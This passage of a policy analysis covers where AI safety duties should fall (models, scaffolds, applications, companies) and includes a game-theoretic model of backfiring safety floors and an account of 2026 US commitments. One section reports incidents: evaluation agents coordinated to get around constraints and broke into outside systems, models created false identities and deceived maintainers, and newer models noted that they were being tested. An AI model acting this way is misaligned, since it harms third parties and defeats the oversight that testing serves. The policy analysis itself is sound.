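| Companies | Internal reviews, clear responsibility and perhaps registration | Paperwork without real control, and an advantage for established firms |
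| Agents | Limits on access, identifiers, and rules for how agents communicate | Too few good tests of how groups of agents behave |
| Cloud services | Checks on customers and automated searches for signs of misuse | Privacy, cost and legitimate work that resembles misuse |

Agent governance covers what people allow software to do on their behalf. A company could prevent an agent from opening certain files, or give it an identifier so others can trace its actions. These measures would work with any base model, but they might not reveal in advance whether two agents that behave well alone will misunderstand each other or collude.

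Cloud companies can see how much computation a customer is using, which model developers may not. A sudden increase could mean that somebody is searching for software flaws on a large scale, but it could also come from a security firm's legitimate work. Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest combining signals. If a classifier flags dangerous content at the same time as computation jumps, the cloud company might inspect selected records, unless the activity fits the known business of a verified customer. A contract or the customer's legal rights may forbid this inspection, and the customer may encrypt its work so that the cloud company cannot read it.

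*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI while people are using it. Major providers already use the underlying technology for 15 of them commercially. But these are ready only for settings where the company running the model cooperates and its users have at most moderate skill. Ansari rated none of the 20 as adequate against a government that runs the model itself and wants to evade them. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, though a second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms and gave the same rating for five.

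### Frontier duties for a small number of systems

Most AI products add nothing to what the most capable models can already do. Goemans and colleagues give language-learning apps, legal assistants and customer service agents as examples. Testing whether each of these could help with weapons or cyberattacks would be expensive and reveal little, so Goemans and colleagues would leave them to existing laws, such as those on product liability and data protection. Epic's clinical summariser, which has a single fixed instruction, would fall into this group.

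A third-party coding assistant or general-purpose agent might be much more capable than its base model. Its builder knows how the scaffold works and can change it, so the builder is best placed to take at least some of the responsibility. The paper proposes that these builders do much of what frontier developers do now, especially if their systems specialise in coding, AI research or cybersecurity. The base model's developer would still test the model with standard scaffolds and larger budgets, and tell the builder what those tests covered.

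This is a sensible way to limit the burden, but the paper does not specify how large an increase counts as significant. That depends on the baseline. Naptime far outperformed GPT-4 Turbo without tools, but a developer that had already tested the model with a similar scaffold would have learned little from it. A better baseline would be the model's results in its developer's strongest test. A builder could run the developer's published tests on its own system and take on frontier duties only if its results were clearly higher. Small firms would still have to do some testing to learn whether the duties applied to them.

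Existing rules based on training would miss many of these systems. For example, the EU's one-third rule for modified models counts only training computation, and a scaffold requires none, however much capability it adds.

Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if other companies took over some of model developers' current duties. But the proposal does not release developers from their own duties, and Google also builds systems, such as Big Sleep, that the additional duties could cover.

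### Whether the base model still sets the limit

One objection to the paper is that scaffolds and computation can only bring out what the base model makes possible. Big Sleep and other well-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. If such models are always necessary, the model remains the best place to intervene. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* that Google released the model first to vetted cyber defenders, so Google seems to accept part of this reasoning.

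Naptime offers some support. Over 20 tries, tools raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score only from 0.19 to 0.21, but raised GPT-4 Turbo's from 0.20 to 1.00. Glazunov and Brand observed that smaller models struggled to use several tools in the right order. They also expected the additional sentence that helped Gemini 1.5 Flash to help GPT-3.5 Turbo, so GPT-3.5 Turbo could probably have scored higher.

Goemans and colleagues reply that the number of dangerous actors can grow even if only the best models have the most advanced abilities. As cheaper models improve and scaffolds spread, more people can reach a level of capability that is already harmful. They want to keep duties on the model and add other kinds of governance.

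The reply is convincing, and the objection does not really conflict with it, because a base model can set the limit even if a simple test does not reveal where that limit is. AISI found that newer models gain more from additional computation, so progress in base models can also increase the gains that come from outside the model. The paper also suggests that duties on models may bring smaller returns over time, but the evidence for this is weaker. Big Sleep improved greatly between 2024 and 2026, but nobody has published how much of the improvement came from Gemini and how much from the rest of the system.

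### Open-weight models

Capability gains from outside the model are harder to manage once a developer publishes the model's weights. A better scaffold invented two years later will work with every copy already downloaded. The developer cannot withdraw those copies, add a filter to them or see how people use them. As computation gets cheaper, more people will also be able to afford large token budgets.

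Goemans and colleagues argue that model-level governance largely depends on closed models staying ahead of open ones, because developers can protect closed models better. On software engineering tasks, the lead is now small. Dan and colleagues found that a system using the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved 97.5% of their 642 tasks, compared with 99.4% for the best system, which used Claude Opus 5. On the 51 hardest tasks, the scores were 88.2% and 98.0%. The two systems used different scaffolds, and ordinary programming is only a rough guide to dangerous abilities, but a builder without access to a closed model has a strong alternative.

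Before publishing a model's weights, a developer has to account for better scaffolds, larger budgets and fine-tuning. It could first host the model for several months and study what customers build, which would give it better evidence for a decision it cannot reverse.

After a model's weights are published, duties can apply only to the organisations that run or adapt it. A company that offers an open-weight model through its own app can monitor conversations and limit access, as Character.AI could when it reportedly built on Llama. A cloud company can check who is renting its computers. If somebody runs the model on a private machine, neither company has any control. Ansari treats such use as outside the scope of most mechanisms in the study. When a platform runs the model, the controls it applies outside the model may still work after fine-tuning.

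Application duties therefore work reasonably well for businesses that adapt open-weight models and want to keep their customers, but they do little to stop an attacker working alone. Possible targets have to partly protect themselves against that attacker. Chrome's security team already uses open-weight models alongside closed ones to find flaws before attackers do. Attackers can study each published fix and exploit the flaw on computers that have not yet updated, so Google is also testing two security releases a week.

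## A game-theoretic test of placing duties on one layer or both

Dividing safety work between a developer and the companies that build on its model helps only if each does its share. If those companies have to make the finished product safe anyway, the developer may decide to do less. Laufer and colleagues study this problem with game theory, the mathematics of decisions in which each side's best choice depends on the other's.

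Laufer uses restaurants as a comparison in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* If a law made restaurants inspect every ingredient but placed no duties on their suppliers, the suppliers might relax their checks and rely on the restaurants to catch bad food.

### The rules of the game

The developer moves first and brings its model to a safety level b0. The downstream developer then adapts the model and raises safety to b1, the level of the finished product. Customers pay r for each unit of final safety. The developer receives a share d of this revenue, and the downstream developer receives the rest. Their profits are:

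- developer: U_G = d·r·b1 − c0·b0²
- downstream developer: U_D = (1 − d)·r·b1 − c1·(b1 − b0)²

The numbers c0 and c1 set the cost of safety work for each firm. Because the formulas square the amount of work, each additional unit costs more than the last.

A rule can set two floors. θG is the lowest b0 the developer may choose, and θD is the lowest b1 the downstream developer may bring to market. Both firms know the floors before they start, and the penalties are heavy enough that neither firm goes below its floor. Either firm can walk away, in which case both earn nothing.

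In the simplest case, r, c0 and c1 all equal 1 and the firms split revenue equally, so d is 0.5. The downstream developer earns half a unit of revenue for each unit of safety it adds. It stops after adding 0.25, because any further work would cost more than it earns. The upstream developer can count on that 0.25 whatever it does, so the same calculation leads it to stop at 0.25 too. Final safety is therefore 0.5. Each firm has revenue of 0.25 and costs of 0.0625, which leaves a profit of 0.1875.

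### How a weak floor lowers safety

Suppose a rule now requires the finished product to reach 0.49, just below the 0.5 it already reaches, and places no duty on the developer. This seemingly harmless rule lets the developer do no safety work, leaving the downstream developer to supply the whole 0.49. The downstream developer spends 0.2401 and earns 0.245, so it keeps 0.0049 and stays in the market. The developer earns 0.245 without spending anything, and final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

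Laufer and colleagues call this *backfiring*, meaning that a safety rule produces less safety than no rule. Without the floor, a developer that did nothing would have had a product at 0.25 and a profit of only 0.125. The floor removes that risk by guaranteeing that somebody else will make up the shortfall.

The same formulas give the results for other floors.

| Floors | Developer's safety (b0) | Final safety (b1) | Developer's profit | Downstream developer's profit |
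|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Downstream 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Downstream 1 | 0.293 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Developer 0.5, downstream 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In this example, a floor on the downstream developer alone backfires if it is set between 0.375 and 0.5. Below 0.375, the developer earns more by continuing to invest, so the floor changes nothing. The floor can therefore reduce final safety by at most about a quarter. The range is wider when the developer takes a larger share of the revenue, starting at 0.45 if the developer gets 20% and at about 0.30 if it gets 80%.

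The headline of Yildirim's (2026) Gizmodo report on the finding, *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, is too broad. In the game, the very weakest floors do no harm, and a floor on the developer alone never backfires. The EU can already enforce duties on model developers but has postponed most duties for high-risk applications, so it is in little danger of this effect for now.

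A strict floor on the downstream developer alone does not backfire either. At a floor of 1, final safety is as high as with floors on both firms. But the downstream developer makes no profit, while the upstream developer earns more than twice what it did without rules. Any unexpected cost would drive the downstream developer out of the market.

A light duty on the developer reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the developer has to reach 0.1, downstream floors between 0.395 and 0.5 still backfire. A developer floor of 0.25, the amount the developer would have chosen without rules, removes the effect.

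### Why floors on both firms can raise both profits

With floors of 0.5 and 1, final safety doubles and each firm's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25, even though a floor only takes options away. Both firms gain because, without floors, they do less safety work than would be best for them jointly. Each pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the revenue that work creates.

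They could try to solve this with a promise. Suppose the developer invests 0.5 because the downstream developer has promised to bring the product to 1. Once the developer has invested, the downstream developer does better by adding only its usual 0.25, which brings the product to 0.75. It then earns 0.3125, compared with 0.25 for keeping its promise. The developer earns 0.125, less than it would have earned with no agreement. A developer that foresees this will not invest 0.5.

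Laufer and colleagues describe this as a form of prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which two parties would both gain from cooperating but each has reason not to. Floors on both firms act as a *commitment device*, because each firm can invest more when it knows the other must too. In the example, the floors raise the firms' combined profit by 0.125, a third of what they earned without rules, so the firms would be willing to pay up to that amount for a scheme that held them to the floors. This may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

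### The general theorems and the simulations

Backfiring is not a peculiarity of these numbers. For the one-number game with quadratic costs (costs that grow with the square of the work), Laufer and colleagues prove two theorems that hold for any split in which both firms receive some revenue:

- **Backfiring.** Some floor on the downstream developer alone, set below the final safety the firms would reach without rules, lowers final safety.
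- **Mutual gain.** If b0 and b1 are the levels without rules, there is some small amount ε such that floors of b0 + ε on the developer and b1 + 2ε on the downstream developer raise both firms' profits.

Laufer and colleagues also analyse a game with a second quantity, performance, both in their 2025 drafts and in the version that *PNAS* published in July 2026. Each firm's costs in this game depend on a coefficient for performance (k_pp), one for safety (k_ss) and one for the interaction between them (k_ps). A positive k_ps means that work on one makes work on the other more expensive. Customers pay r_p for each unit of performance and r_s for each unit of safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that backfiring floors exist if, for both firms,

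k_ps < min(√(k_pp·k_ss), k_pp·r_s/r_p, k_ss·r_p/r_s).

This condition means that working on both safety and performance is not so expensive that a firm would choose only one. It holds whenever the two kinds of work are independent or help each other. The theorem on mutual gain requires the absolute value of k_ps to be below the same limit, which excludes cases in which safety and performance strongly help each other. In those cases, the market may already reward enough of both, so floors could still raise safety but might not raise profits.

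Laufer and colleagues also solved the two-quantity game by computer for about 100,000 pairs of floors, with independent costs and an equal split. Some pairs lowered safety, and others raised both firms' profits. They then let the firms negotiate the split once the firms knew the floors. Across 49,686 games, they tried settling the negotiation by maximising the sum of the two profits, their product, or the smaller profit.

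Some floors reduced safety under each method, but only modestly and within a narrow range. A wider range of floors benefited both firms. The highest combined profit again came from floors of 0.5 and 1.

If the firms in the one-number game negotiate the split to maximise their combined profit under the 0.49 floor, the developer takes about 88% of the revenue and invests 0.245, almost as much as before. Final safety is still 0.49, and the downstream developer earns nothing. The opening example, in which the developer abandons safety work entirely, is therefore an extreme result of fixing the split in advance.

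In the 2025 simulations, when only the downstream developer had a safety floor, the upstream developer invested only in performance and left all the safety work to the downstream firm. This held whether work on performance made safety work cheaper or more expensive.

### Penalties without a regulator

In the game, firms obey the floors because breaking them is never profitable. A voluntary framework needs another way to make firms comply. In the worked example, a downstream developer that promises 1 but stops at 0.75 gains 0.0625. If the other side always notices, a penalty slightly above that amount is enough to deter it. If the other side notices only one time in four, the penalty has to exceed 0.25, which is the downstream developer's entire profit from keeping its promise.

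A contract between the two firms is the closest substitute. Laufer and colleagues point out that their floors are equivalent to a contract that specifies more than how to divide revenue. OpenAI could agree to run specified tests on its model and Epic could agree to validate the summaries, and each would owe the other money if it didn't. Epic's obligation could also depend on OpenAI doing its part first, which would prevent a developer from leaving all the work to its customer.

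Such a contract requires two firms that can check each other's work and both have something to lose. A developer with 18,000 business customers is more likely to offer them all the same terms. Contracts also cover only part of the supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* describes an "accountability horizon", a term from earlier research for companies' limited view beyond their direct contractual partners. A hospital that buys from Epic, for example, has no direct way to hold OpenAI accountable.

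Procurement requirements can act as a floor when losing the sale would hurt the seller. The danger is that the buyer sets a standard only for the finished product. A hospital that asked Epic for a modest accuracy score but asked nothing about the model would recreate the 0.49 floor. It could avoid this by asking for evidence that only the developer can provide.

The game supports this advice. If safety work costs the downstream developer ten times as much (c1 = 10), the firms reach a safety level of only 0.275 without rules. A downstream floor of 0.49 then makes the upstream developer raise its safety work from 0.25 to about 0.33, because otherwise the downstream developer would leave the market. A requirement on the product can therefore shift safety work to the upstream developer when nobody downstream can do it cheaply.

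Insurance raises a similar problem. An insurer that covers a hospital only if doctors check every summary sets a minimum standard for the hospital's work, and the developer may rely on it. To affect the developer, the insurer would have to sell it cover too, or recover money from it after a claim. Product liability law can help because, as Wang and colleagues explain, everyone who helped supply a defective product can be liable to the injured person, and the court leaves them to sort out who finally pays. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws the same lesson from the economics of accident law: when several parties can reduce a risk, any party not exposed to the loss will tend to invest too little in reducing it.

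In the game, a pledge with no consequences cannot hold the downstream developer to a higher standard, but it also cannot backfire, because the model developer has no reason to rely on it. A scheme is riskier if it can hold application builders or deployers to a modest standard but cannot bind model developers. The safety frameworks that frontier companies write for themselves do not have this flaw, since they put the duties on the model developer.

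Promises can also work between firms that deal with each other repeatedly, but the firms in this game play only once. Suppose the two firms renew their agreement every year, and the developer returns to its old level of 0.25 for good after a broken promise. The downstream developer would gain 0.0625 in the year it cheated and lose 0.0625 in every later year. It would therefore do better to keep the promise if it valued next year's profit at least half as much as this year's. The developer would still need to detect the cheating, which is much easier with one large partner than with thousands of small ones.

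### A reply with competing downstream firms

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds no backfiring in a different game-theoretic model. One developer sells access to several competing companies, such as travel agencies with customer service chatbots. The developer first chooses how much to spend on safety. It then negotiates a fee with each company separately, and the companies decide how much safety training to add and how much to sell. Only the companies suffer directly when a chatbot gives bad advice, but the developer can charge more for a safer AI model.

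In this model, a floor on the downstream companies never reduces anyone's investment, and a floor on the developer never reduces total investment. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' results to their simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining.

The main difference seems to be how the downstream companies respond to the developer. In Tsoy's model, each company has a target level of safety and makes up whatever the developer leaves undone. A floor below that level changes nothing, because the developer could already rely on the companies to fill the gap. In Laufer and colleagues' example, the downstream developer adds 0.25 whatever it receives, so a developer that cuts its own work loses revenue, but a floor removes that loss.

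Real companies might behave either way. Duke sets a fixed target, a score above 85% on a shared record-searching task, so its staff would have to make up for a weaker model. A small firm that adds a standard filter and an hour of testing to any model behaves more like the downstream developer in the earlier game. Whether a weak application duty is dangerous may depend on which kind of firm is more common.

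Tsoy does find a reason for developers to invest too little in safety. A safer model benefits all of a developer's customers, and together they would sometimes be willing to pay for more safety, but they don't because each negotiates alone. An industry group that bargained for its members could in principle help. The developer also invests more in safety when it charges a subscription than when it charges per token.

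Tsoy's model assumes perfect enforcement and identical downstream companies, and it covers ordinary errors but not catastrophic risks. Its result therefore does not prove that weak rules are safe in general, just as the earlier game does not prove that they are dangerous. Tsoy also warns that strict floors could slow adoption or make the developer leave the market.

Neither model includes several developers competing for the same customers. Laufer and colleagues suggest that such competition could reduce backfiring, because customers could choose the developer that invested more in safety. Competition can also discourage investment in safety. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn in which developers race to build more powerful AI. Customers can reward safety only if they can see it, and a company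 in a race may reach the market sooner by investing less in it.

### Safety is more than one number

Laufer and colleagues measure safety on a single scale, so a unit of work by the developer counts as much as a unit by the downstream developer. In actual products, safety varies by type of harm. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) found that a set of open-weight models complied with 14.7% of harmful requests about human trafficking but 85.7% of those about surveillance. A product could therefore meet a single minimum for average safety and still have a serious weakness in one area.

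The two firms' work is often not interchangeable either. Epic could not make up for missing biological weapons tests by checking more patient summaries. If a rule for clinical products measured only the accuracy of summaries, OpenAI could cut its weapons testing without making it any harder for Epic to comply.

LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) advises policymakers to identify a harm precisely and then find the actor best able to prevent it. Laufer objects that this ignores how the other companies will respond. LawAI's advice works well for tasks that only one company can do. Laufer's objection applies when both could do the task, such as reducing toxic output, because a duty on one company gives the other an excuse to stop.

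A voluntary framework can handle such shared tasks by giving both firms a part. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) makes a company responsible for a task if it has enough information and ability to carry it out, or much more than others have. Two companies can meet the "enough" test at once, so neither can escape a task by arguing that the other would do it better. The framework would still have to specify how much each must do.

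The assumption that customers pay for safety matters even more. If customers paid nothing for it, the firms in the game would do no safety work without rules, and a floor could not make things worse. But it would only add to the firms' costs, so they would no longer both gain from it. Hospitals probably pay for accurate summaries, but the victims of a cyberattack or a biological weapon may never have bought anything from either firm. A firm can also earn more from a companion chatbot by encouraging a user's dependence. The commercial case for joint commitments is therefore weakest for some of the most serious harms.

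### Evidence from other industries

Laufer and colleagues present no data on real firms. They say their theorems show what can happen, not what existing laws do, and note that there were few observable examples of AI safety regulation. Instead, they offer two comparisons from other industries.

In the 1990s, courts held the online service Prodigy liable for what its users posted because it employed moderators to review their posts, while its rival CompuServe, which did not moderate, escaped liability. Congress passed Section 230, which shields internet services from such claims, partly because it worried that companies would stop moderating. The episode supports the general point that a badly designed duty can discourage protective work, but the mechanism differs from the one in the game. The law penalised Prodigy for doing the work, whereas a company in the game stops because it expects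 another to take over.

The second comparison is closer. Investigators documented fatal crashes involving firms that delivered parcels for Amazon under its strict financial and management policies. Amazon denies liability and says the contractors are responsible. Some labour regulators favour "joint employment", under which both companies would share duties to workers, similar to the joint floors in the game. But these cases do not establish that Amazon spent less on safety *because* its contractors had legal duties, which a test of the theory would require.

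AI may soon offer a better test. The Joint Commission's certification sets expectations for hospitals but not for model developers. Researchers could compare how much clinical testing developers do and disclose before and after their customers adopt the certification. They would need to separate its effect from that of rapid model improvement, perhaps by comparing developers whose customers adopted it early with those whose customers did not.

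## The US commitments of 2026 and the company as the unit

In 2026 the US government and the largest AI developers agreed on two voluntary schemes that apply to different units. The first, which followed an executive order in June, lets developers submit a new model for federal review before release. The second, which six companies signed in September, mainly concerns how each company supervises its own work. Between the two agreements, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during testing.

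### A June order about cyber capability

President Trump signed the executive order on 2 June. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May.

Most of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, concerns defending computers against attack. Its third section gave federal agencies 60 days to do two things. They had to create a classified way of measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have reached it. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

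- ask the government whether a model under development is covered,
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners",
- help the government choose the partners who get early access.

The order states that nothing in this section authorises a compulsory licence for developing or releasing a model.

The unit is therefore the model, and only its hacking ability triggers the review. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, but was poor at hacking, would stay below the threshold. A model that deceived its users, as GPT-6.1 Astra did in OpenAI's tests, might also stay below it. The narrow focus does suit the reviewers, because the NSA presumably knows of software flaws and attack methods that no company's testers know about.

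The order imposes no duties on companies that build or deploy applications. They are mainly beneficiaries, since officials must help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The closest thing to a rule about use is an instruction to the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

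### The unpublished review framework

Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the agencies met their 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On 4 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies discussed the framework at the White House and agreed to take part.

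Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people familiar with the process. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), the framework reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national security risk. One person familiar with the briefing said that it did not clearly define either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Under the framework, developers should submit models that are as close to launch-ready as possible, and officials from several parts of the administration will review them.

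Reviewing a finished model lets officials examine nearly the same thing that customers will use, but they may not see it until its developer has been running it internally for months. During the review, the model would reportedly stay in a high-security environment that logs access in detail and limits use by the developer's own employees. This is the only reported provision that affects internal use, and it would last 30 days at most.

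CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the government had still not released the framework's text. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked among other things whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters to AISI, the UK institute, which depends on such access for its tests.

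Critics also doubt that the review is voluntary. In the week after Trump signed the order, the government banned foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, an episode the Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result a de facto preapproval regime, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the framework is voluntary "in name only".

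The government could not lawfully have imposed a licence through this order. Just Security explains that a licence would have required either authority from an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new law from Congress. Both restrictions in June came before the agencies had finished the framework, so they are poor evidence of how its reviews work, though they help explain why a developer might feel unable to refuse one.

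### Agents that reached outside systems

OpenAI's incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, started inside OpenAI. Two OpenAI security researchers, Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton, described it at a conference in August, and Nolan summarises a journalist's account of their talk. In early May, agents in an evaluation of an unreleased model were struggling to complete security tasks under the normal constraints, and they began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes gradually became a kind of message board, where agents shared partial results and handed over work. The activity eventually led to a break-in at Hugging Face.

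The causes were partly organisational. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored concerns its staff had raised months earlier about the cybersecurity of its models. According to emails the newspaper saw, executives called for faster testing, and the testing went ahead without appropriate security checks.

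The other main case took place at AISI in July. While measuring the cyber capabilities of two models, the institute deliberately gave them internet access and switched off important safety classifiers. It later counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions came from a few connected behaviours, such as creating false identities and deceiving the people who maintain real software. AISI reports that no harm resulted, and it is building new network controls and live monitoring.

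AISI replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks, even though the model often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement hard to interpret.

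The risk at AISI therefore came from both the model and the test setup. The model had a tendency to act against strangers, which it would also have had in other products. But the test ran on an open network without classifiers, and the same model on a closed network could not have contacted anyone. Only Anthropic could retrain the model, but AISI could have closed the network in advance.

A test can also involve a contractor. Nolan reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 gained unintended internet access after the testing firm Irregular set up an evaluation incorrectly, and that the model then broke into another company's systems. Irregular stressed that the model had not escaped from a secure environment. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluations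 and entered other organisations' systems without permission.

### Why the existing duties did not fit

A review before release would have come at the wrong time in both main cases. The agents at OpenAI began coordinating long before the model was ready for release, and AISI tested Mythos 5 after Anthropic had already released it. The review might still have helped indirectly if officials had noticed the tendency in Mythos 5 and warned later testers. To do that, they would have had to examine the model's behaviour as well as its ability, and the June order covers only ability.

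Rules for applications usually start with a product and its users, covering questions such as whether a summary is accurate or a chatbot is suitable for a child. In these tests, OpenAI and AISI were not serving customers, and the people affected had never agreed to deal with either organisation.

A framework could close this gap by treating a test as a use. An agent with tools and a task is already a system under Sun and colleagues' definition, so whoever runs it could have a duty to contain it. This duty would cover AISI and Irregular, which a framework written only for developers would miss. But it would need a threshold, because thousands of companies test harmless agents every day.

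Criminal law is a poor substitute because the main US statute on computer break-ins generally requires intent to gain unauthorised access, and nobody at OpenAI or AISI appears to have intended that. A civil case may clarify who is responsible. Duball describes a class action over the Hugging Face incident in which the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI broke a Californian law on computer access and that the agents' autonomy is no defence.

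### What six companies signed in September

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

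The terms fit on one page. Each company promises "four layers of controls and audits".

| Layer | What the company promises | What the duty concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats; ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Models |
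| Internal checks | Empower a team to confirm that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | The company |
| External checks | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work | The company |
| Board oversight | Give an independent committee of directors the job of receiving reports from these teams and auditors, and of ensuring repairs | The company |

Only the first layer concerns what models do, and it is much broader than the June order. It covers biology, chemistry and alignment as well as cyber capability, and it applies from training onwards. The promise about unintended access is clearly a response to the summer's incidents. A company could argue that a separate evaluation, like the one at OpenAI in May, is part of neither training nor deployment, but the promise about hacking would be hard to read as excluding such an evaluation.

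The other three layers concern people and procedures, which model tests cannot assess. If OpenAI's staff warned executives about weak security today, the second layer should give them a team with the power to act, and the fourth a route to the board. But neither guarantees that anyone will listen, since OpenAI already had a Safety Advisory Group and the warnings reported by the New York Times still had too little effect.

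The accord also avoids the hardest problem in a model-based framework, deciding which models are covered. It refers to "frontier models" without a numerical threshold. The lack of a threshold matters little for companies that have signed by name, but it would matter if a newcomer said its models were not at the frontier.

Using the company as the unit also requires defining which company is meant. xAI, for example, is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A committee of SpaceX's directors would have to oversee rockets and satellites as well as AI, while a committee inside xAI might have little power over its parent. An independent committee is also harder to achieve at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace directors who oppose him.

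The accord contains almost no commitments specific to applications. Several signatories run chatbots with very large numbers of users, but the accord's listed areas of risk include neither emotional dependence nor discrimination. It does not cover builders and deployers such as Epic and the San Diego hospital.

### A "morally binding" promise

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies "have to self-police". He said he would name someone to oversee it in the coming days, after consulting the industry, and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". The four layers provide for neither an overseer nor a committee, so an overseer would have to rely on the companies' cooperation or on powers from elsewhere.

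Duball reports that the signing came with no enforcement mechanism. Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. A public promise can still have legal consequences, as the Pieces Technologies case in Texas showed. The promise to create a board committee is easy to check, but a promise of "robust" controls is much harder to disprove than an advertised error rate.

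METR's two reviews of Anthropic's risk report are an example of how the external check could work. However, the report predates the accord, so the reviews do not show that the accord has led to any new audits. The accord also does not require a company to publish its auditor's findings.

Two signatories, Zuckerberg and Amodei, called the accord a "start." Huang argued that safety does not conflict with innovation, because companies can also create technology that improves safety. Trump argued that models are so complex that it is very hard for outsiders to examine them. The companies could point to OpenAI's decision, confirmed the day before, to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra without a regulator's order.

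Some outside experts supported this approach. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety research. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" that leaves questions unanswered.

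Narayanan's colleague Robin Jia objected to relying so heavily on self-policing when hacking incidents will have greater consequences as models improve. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation, and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, speaking about the containment failures, called voluntary reports insufficient and asked for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate, and more visibility into companies' internal use of models.

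Rugaber and colleagues also observe that the signatories already take some of these measures or had previously promised them. This weakens the claim that the accord changed much at the most careful companies, though the accord could still matter at a company that had no external evaluator or board committee. The signatories disagree with the administration about what comes next. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, contrasts Amodei's description of the accord as a start with a post by David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, who treated the matter as settled because the companies were "accepting responsibility".

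The text says that writing the steps into law "may make sense" over time, and that the companies will carry them out regardless. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update standards and best practices. If Congress later wrote those standards into law, six large companies would have drafted the rules for everyone else.

### Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulation that places duties on large developers. Regulation would bring the enforcement that the Joint Commitment lacks, but their reasons for focusing on large developers also apply to voluntary frameworks.

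They object that a rule triggered by a model's properties depends on measurements that quickly go out of date. Training computation, for example, has become a poorer guide to capability as developers get more from a model after its main training run. As computation gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will also cover smaller firms and less remarkable models. The model is also only one source of danger at a company, which must guard its weights and research secrets and decide what its agents may do.

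They object to use-based rules because these place the burden on the many people and businesses that use AI, most of whom pose no unusual risk. Such rules can slow the spread of helpful products without addressing the most serious dangers, because a developer can lose control of a model, or have it stolen, before anyone uses it commercially. The events at OpenAI in 2026 are a good example of what they had in mind.

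They would therefore select companies by a measure such as yearly spending, so that a regulator could examine all of a company's work, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes decisions about risk. Financial supervisors similarly examine a bank as an institution as well as its individual products.

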